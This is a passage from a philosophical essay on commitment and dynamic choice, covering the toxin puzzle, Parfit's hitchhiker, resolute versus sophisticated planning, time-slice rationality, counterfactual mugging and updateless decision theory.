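The same reasoning supports a review before a step that is hard to reverse. In an example Hammond develops from work on village projects, an agency plans to deepen a well. Its first analysis covers the drilling, the pump and the effect of more water on local prices. It then realises that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It can still commission a groundwater survey before it drills, but the survey costs money and the village has to wait longer for its water.

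Under the European Commission's precautionary principle, policymakers should not carry out a policy that might cause harm while scientists still disagree about the risk, but they may review that decision when more information becomes available. Hammond sees this as one possible way to allow for consequences missing from the present analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle gives governments no guidance once they take a wider view, because waiting can cause harm too. Waiting may also lead to unforeseen possibilities. Marta's calculation avoids this objection only because she put a number on surprises under both options.

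Committing early has a similar drawback. *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think of considerations that would have changed the commitment. A later review would help, but an agent whose preferences will change could use it to abandon the commitment. If Omar's commitment to the reward of 15 allowed a review on day 2, he would use it to take the 10. He cannot limit the review to a list of approved reasons, because the review is meant for reasons he has not thought of yet. But he can hold it on day 1, when he would still prefer to wait for the 15 unless he had discovered something new.

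## Keeping, revising or binding: what to do with a plan that fails the check

If Omar makes no commitment, he will reach day 2 able to take the reward of 10 and no longer liking his plan to wait. He can take the 10, or wait anyway because that was the plan. Earlier, he could also have planned around his change of mind or paid to make waiting certain. His best course depends on how much control he has over his later choices, and on whether a plan he once had good reason to adopt gives him any reason to follow it now.

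### What each course needs

The potential addict, who will prefer to continue once she has started, has the same four courses.

| Course | What she needs | Value before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| Start, and revise the plan when she wants to | Nothing | 0 |
| Plan around the revision by abstaining | A correct forecast of what she would do | 6 |
| Bind herself to stop, then start | A device she can set up beforehand | 10, less its cost |
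| Start, and keep to the plan | The ability to stop when she would rather continue | 10 |

She may not know whether she has that ability. If she thinks she will stop as planned with probability k, starting is worth 10k to her. That is better than abstaining only if k is above 0.6. At k = 0.8, starting is worth 8, so she should accept a loss of up to 2 in exchange for a guarantee that she will stop. If k is below 0.6, she should accept a loss of up to 4 for the guarantee, and abstain if she can't get it. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalise or remove one's later options may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control. For the potential addict, that is true only if k is close to 1.

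Planning around a revision means treating one's own later conduct as a fact, which can look like evasion. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write an article. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't. He expects that he would never write it, so he declines. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends taking such predictions into account, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage their predictable failings. He also grants that the charge of evasion has some truth. The charge seems fair if the professor could write the article simply by deciding to, but unfair if he has sincerely decided to many times before and never written anything.

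### When the reward depends on the plan

Omar's and the potential addict's plans fail because their preferences change. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a plan that fails without any such change. A billionaire offers Nora a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He can tell what she intends, and if she qualifies, the money will be in her account tomorrow morning. She keeps it whether or not she drinks. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

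Suppose the million is worth 100 to her and the illness costs her 10.

| Nora's choice about the toxin | Value as a plan tonight | Value tomorrow, with the money in her account |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 90 | 90 |
| Don't drink | 0 | 100 |

Her best plan is to drink, but tomorrow afternoon that plan will fail the check. She will have forgotten nothing and learned nothing unexpected, and she will rank the outcomes as she does tonight. If she foresees tonight that she won't drink, it is hard to see how she can intend to, so she gets nothing.

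One explanation of her difficulty is that a person can form an intention only by considering reasons for the act itself, and the million is a reason to intend to drink, not a reason to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* points out that this explanation is too strong, because people sometimes sensibly form an intention for the benefits of having it, such as when they expect it to stay firmer than any alternative.

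Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has the same problem with more at stake. Nora's car has broken down in the desert. A passing driver offers to take her home if she will pay him when they arrive, and he can see from her face whether she intends to. If the rescue is worth 100 and the fare is 1, a plan to pay is worth 99 and a plan not to pay is worth 0. Once she is home, paying leaves her with 99 and refusing leaves her with 100.

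The earlier proof doesn't guarantee that Nora's best plan passes, even though she maximises expected utility and has perfect recall. It assumes that changing what an agent does from some decision point onwards doesn't affect her chance of reaching that point. That assumption fails for Nora. If she plans not to pay, she never reaches home, and if she plans not to drink, she never faces the vial with a million in the bank. An ordinary decision tree attaches utilities to paths through the problem, so it can't represent a driver or a donor who responds to the plan itself.

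### Why resolute agents do better

Edward McClennen, whose book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) introduced many philosophers to the resolute planner, argued that sophisticated planners lose out by acting on their foresight, as Omar does when he settles for the 7 on day 1. The table shows what each course is worth to Omar on each day, counting only what is still to come.

| Course | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
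|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 7 on day 1 | 4.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Take the 10 on day 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Wait for the 15 on day 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Omar does better by being resolute and waiting than by being sophisticated, judged by his preferences on each of the three days. This result is stronger than the one for the potential addict, whose later self would have preferred to continue.

A critic will point to the 10 in the last column and say that on day 2 Omar is choosing between 10 and 9, not between being resolute and being sophisticated. McClennen's supporters can answer that if Omar would take the 10, and knows it, he never reaches day 2 with the choice still open. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen extends the argument to shared rules. People who treat a rule only as a maxim, to follow when it suits them, have to settle for a second-best outcome when they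 could have done better by treating the rule as a real constraint.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, judges ways of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes if she uses them, and he counts the acts they make possible as well as the acts they recommend. The usual method instead judges each act by whether it makes the agent's life go best from then on. For Gauthier, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if the agent can see at the time that another act would serve her better. Nora gets 90 if she deliberates in a way that lets her drink the toxin and 0 if she doesn't, so on his view she should drink it.

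To make this seem less strange, Gauthier supposes that the donor would also accept an arrangement in which Nora lies strapped to a couch all night, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that a bad night and a day's illness are worth enduring for a million dollars. Gauthier says it must then be rational for her to just decide to drink the toxin, since that gets her the same money and a night's sleep.

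Gauthier's opponents accept that deciding to drink would be the best thing for her to do, if she could, but they deny that this makes drinking rational. The straps settle what will happen in the morning, whereas a decision leaves her free to change her mind when she has no reason left to drink. Gauthier thinks this position makes rationality an obstacle that a rational agent has to get around, and that we should prefer an account on which it isn't one.

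Even if it was rational to adopt a plan, it may not be rational to carry it out. In an example of Parfit's, a robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children unless the owner opens the safe. The owner swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but nobody would call his raving afterwards rational. *On the Rationalist Solution* makes this point against Gauthier and concludes that he has not ruled out cases in which it is rational to become irrational. It also rejects the idea that Nora's intention is a promise to herself that she is obliged to keep.

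Nora could also get the money by making what the psychiatrist George Ainslie calls a private side bet, which *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) discusses as a remedy for such cases. She stakes her trust in her own resolutions on keeping this one. If she cares enough about that trust to value it at more than 10, drinking is the better choice even tomorrow afternoon, so the plan passes the check.

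### When keeping to a plan is fatal

Parfit's main objection to Gauthier concerns threats. In *Bombs and Coconuts* (2001), Parfit imagines that you regularly threaten to set off bombs, hoping to make him your slave, and that you always carry out your threats. You can tell a good deal about what he is disposed to do, so his best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow both of you up unless he gives you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, he should keep the coconut, even though you will both die.

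Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his principle. In the revised version, acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The man with the coconut no longer has reason to believe this, but Nora does, because drinking leaves her with 90 and she would have had nothing without the intention. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier likewise says that a rational agent can't commit herself to an act if she believes performing it would leave her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

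The revised principle gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it brings the view closer to the critics' position. If the agent may consider how things have turned out before deciding whether to act on her disposition, someone will ask why she may not also consider whether the money is already in the bank.

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2022) proposes that when forming an intention would advance an agent's aims, she should revise those aims so that carrying it out advances them too. For example, two prisoners who would both do better by keeping an agreement must come to care more about keeping promises than about getting shorter sentences. If Nora revises her aims in this way and comes to care about drinking the toxin, she acts on her present preferences when she drinks it, so there is no need to explain how a past plan can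 outweigh them. But acquiring that preference may be no easier for her than forming the intention.

### Anticipated regret

Michael Bratman also thinks plans can give an agent reason to resist her present preferences, but he disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. His central cases are ones like Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up. Yet the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000 with all the money.

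Suppose he plans to stop at setting 15. When he gets there, he prefers 16, as he knew he would. His preferences haven't changed, but they are cyclic, so every plan to stop before the end fails the check.

Bratman's answer is a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts: at the plan's end, the agent will be glad if she stuck with the resolution, and she will regret it if she didn't. The self-torturer meets both parts, because if a slight preference for the next setting is enough to make him move at 15, it will be enough at every later setting, and he will end up in agony. Nora does not meet them, because by tomorrow evening she will have the million whether or not she drinks, and she will have nothing to regret if she left the vial alone. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that looking back in this way offers a particularly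 compelling resolution of the toxin puzzle, but it does not get Nora the money.

The condition gives an awkward answer about the potential addict. If she continues, she will later value addiction at 10 and stopping at 4, so she won't regret abandoning her plan. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, and he could say the same about a lack of regret, but he would then need something else to determine which of her two sets of preferences she should act on. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and bases commitment instead on whether the agent would judge, looking back on both the intention and the act, that she can trust herself.

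More recently, Bratman has moved away from the claim that a rational planner acts against her present preferences. He suggests instead that when rationality requires her to keep to a plan, there may be rational pressure on her to change those preferences. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he grounds the stability of plans in self-governance over time, and this supports only what he calls "a modest plan conservatism".

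Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never determine whether she finishes, but a whole afternoon of it will keep her from finishing. She has to stop in time, and many different moments would do. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop at a tolerable setting, and it doesn't matter whether he had decided on 15 beforehand. If they are right, his goal of a life without agony explains why he should stop, and his plan adds little.

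### Leaving the question closed

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton defends resolutions without claiming that it is rational to act against one's considered judgement. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed to stand firm against desires a person expects to have. Temptation often changes her judgement as well as her desires. If Omar weighs the two rewards again on day 2, he will conclude that the 10 is better. If he doesn't reopen the question, he never reaches that conclusion, so he can wait without acting against his judgement.

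Omar's habit of not reconsidering is then what needs defending, and a habit can be reasonable because it works out well over many occasions. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's principle, an agent can skip a second check only while nothing has changed. Holton goes further, because Omar's preferences have changed and the habit keeps him from asking whether that matters.

A person who never reconsiders will also walk up to Hanna's landslip, or book an ice-cream van for the beach. Holton thinks she should reconsider if circumstances have changed in a way that defeats the purpose of the resolution, but not merely because the expected temptation has arrived. She may find it hard to tell the two apart. *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief* describes the dilemma of an agent who, at the time of action, gets further evidence that clarifies her reasons or only appears to.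 For example, Omar may conclude on day 2 that the 15 is less certain than he thought, but he has a motive to conclude this.

Holton's approach helps less with the toxin, because Nora has to spend several hours keeping herself from thinking about whether to drink it, with the vial in front of her and the money already in her account.

Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat keeping intentions steady as a rational capacity in its own right. On this account, people can be weak-willed even when they do what they currently judge best, as Omar would be on day 2.

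### Why the past may not matter

Defenders of resoluteness all accept that an agent's past, such as a plan or resolution she made, can bear on what she should do now. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that when we judge rationality, the relation between a person at one time and the same person at another is no different from the relation between two people.

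This seems wrong about someone like Hedden's physicist Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal. But physicists at a conference can disagree about the same interpretations without anyone being irrational. Hedden replies that Frank has the same evidence all day, while the physicists at the conference have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they too should agree. He also asks us to imagine a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds two exact duplicates in different cities. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the traveller, but we don't need to settle this to say what each duplicate should believe, because that depends on the evidence each one has.

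*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), also by Hedden, applies the view to action, using a case adapted from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with left-wing views will inherit $100,000 at the age of 60. He can now sign a contract that will give half of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by 60 he will be just as firmly right-wing and will want to give the other half to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other age. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because the two cancel out.

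The nobleman ends up making both donations. Hedden argues that he need not have been irrational at any point. In his view, an agent can be rationally required only to make decisions that she is able to make at the time, and nobody ever decided on the pair of donations. The nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60 are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and get a worse result than if both had cooperated. If the young man believed that he could settle what he does at 60 by deciding it now, he should have decided to donate early and not late. Otherwise, he was right to donate early.

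The same answer applies to Nora. She should leave the vial alone in the afternoon. Whether she should decide tonight to drink it depends on whether she can make that decision, given what she expects to do.

One might object that some sequences of choices seem foolish in themselves, such as paying a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody explains this reaction without any norm that applies over time. We want to tell flattering and plausible stories about ourselves, and swapping back makes the story foolish, when keeping the apple would have hidden the folly.

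A more serious objection is that Hedden's view seems to let people throw away evidence. If a person deletes an inconvenient memory and then believes exactly what her remaining evidence supports, she meets every requirement at every moment. Other critics point out that reasoning takes time, so a theory that judges only single moments can't explain what is wrong with a bad train of thought. Defenders of the time-slice view can answer that a pattern of reasoning is good if it tends to produce better beliefs at each time.

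The dispute about action is over why the present should have this authority. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, identifies an assumption shared by standard theories of rational choice, that the present is privileged. Hedden can answer that the present decision is the only one the agent can now make. A follower of Gauthier will agree, but object that this doesn't settle what standard the agent should use to make it.

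### Paying after the coin has landed

Nora's intention has already gotten her the money or the ride home by the time she has to act on it. *Counterfactual Mugging*, by Vladimir Nesov, describes a case in which she is asked to pay even though she has received nothing and never will. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, tells Nora that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided that it predicted she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

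Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth $0. After tails, paying costs Nora $100 and gets her nothing. The earlier proof fails here because this case violates its other assumption, that changing the agent's actions at one decision point leaves the value of the remaining paths unchanged. If Nora switches from paying to refusing, the tails branch improves by $100, but the heads branch, which never leads to this choice, falls from $10,000 to $0.

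If she had known about the offer beforehand, she could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if she refused. Nesov rules this out by having her hear about the offer only after the coin has landed, so she has no earlier plan to follow and can only consider the plan she would have made.

Gauthier's condition appears to count against paying. If Nora had committed to paying on tails, keeping that commitment would leave her $100 worse off than never having made it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory also recommend refusing.

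One reply to Nesov's post uses an example meant to make paying seem natural. A company is selling lottery tickets at $100 each for a single prize of $10,000, and only two are left. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob, unlike Omega, has spent money on your behalf, and you will want him to do you favours again, whereas you will never see Omega again.

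### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a decision theory on which Nora pays. In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a policy, which like a plan gives an action for every observation she might make. The best policy π is the one with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) u(w, π),

where P(w) is the probability that possibility w had from the earlier standpoint, and u(w, π) is the utility of following π if w is true. Whatever the agent then observes, she does what this policy prescribes, without first replacing P by probabilities conditional on the observation.

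An updateless agent uses what she observes to find which instruction in her policy applies, but not to rule out branches when she works out what the instructions should be. Nora's policy is to pay if Omega asks for the money, so she has to notice that it has asked, but she still takes the heads branch into account in choosing that policy. Ines would launch after a positive report with or without updating, because what she does then has no effect on what happens after a negative one. An updateless agent also drinks the toxin, pays the driver in town and, in the absentminded driver's position, keeps to the plan made in the bar.

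The obvious objection is that Nora ignores something she knows. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 instead of $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying was still worth $5,000 − $4,500 = $500, so an updateless Nora hands over $9,000 for the sake of a prize she knows nobody will pay. DiGiovanni points out in *Against dynamic consistency* that her policy makes the most money only for someone who is still uncertain how the coin landed. Nora knows how it landed, so defending her policy on the grounds that it makes the most money assumes the point in dispute.

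Her defenders ask her to imagine that Omega had instead told her the coin landed heads, but that she gets nothing because she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the kind of person who pays, and to be that kind of person, she has to pay when the coin lands tails. The argument is stronger in a variant where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 on either result, and one who always refuses ends up with nothing. The payer is therefore certain to do better, rather than doing better only on average as in the original case, although her payment still doesn't bring about the reward.

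DiGiovanni, who accepts Hedden's view, agrees that the earlier Nora would gain if she could make her later self pay. But merely intending to pay doesn't bind her later self, any more than endorsing a social norm binds other people to follow it. Intentions do seem to bind people in everyday life. DiGiovanni's explanation is that usually nothing relevant changes between the decision and the act, or that the earlier effort makes the later act more attractive. Once someone has talked herself into going to the gym, going is easier for her than turning back. Earlier effort doesn't make handing $100 to Omega more attractive in this way.

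The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in reply why the hitchhiker Nora, if she would gladly set up a bomb in the desert to blow off her arm unless she pays in town, shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with the case of a different passenger's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the child does. She finds the child safe in town with a frail and harmless driver, who demands that she burn $5. Burning it can't make the rescue any more likely, so she has no reason to do it. On the time-slice view, Nora in town is in the same position, so she has no reason to pay either.

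Updateless agents also have to decide which earlier standpoint to use. Another reply to Nesov introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose Nora expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Planning to pay Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and planning to refuse is worth $10,000p, so she should plan to pay only if p is below about a third. Once she meets Omega, p is practically zero, but an updateless agent has to use the earlier value.

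There may not even be an earlier standpoint. Suppose Omega uses a difficult sum instead of the coin, paying if the answer is odd and asking for money if it is even. Someone who has not done the sum might think the two equally likely. But if Nora did it years ago, or could always see the answer at a glance, she was never both uncertain about it and able to gain from a policy of paying. DiGiovanni accepts that convincing oneself of updateless theory in advance might be useful, but thinks this justification fails when no earlier self could have benefited.

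### What to ask on day 2

If Omar asked for advice with the 10 in front of him, Hedden would consider only what Omar now believes and wants, and would tell him to take the 10. McClennen would ask whether Omar could have got this far, and done as well on the earlier days, if he had known that he would give in. Gauthier would ask whether Omar expected to do better by making and keeping this commitment than by making none. Bratman would ask him to imagine looking back on each choice at the end of the week. Holton would ask whether anything has happened since Omar made the resolution, other than the temptation it was meant to resist.

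An updateless adviser would choose the policy that looked best before Omar learned what he now knows. But Omar has learned nothing, so going back to his earlier beliefs doesn't help him unless he also goes back to his earlier preferences, which he would need a separate reason to do. If he asks for advice on day 0, he should first work out how likely he is to follow it. If he expects to take the 10 regardless of the advice, he should bind himself with the ticket that pays only on day 3.
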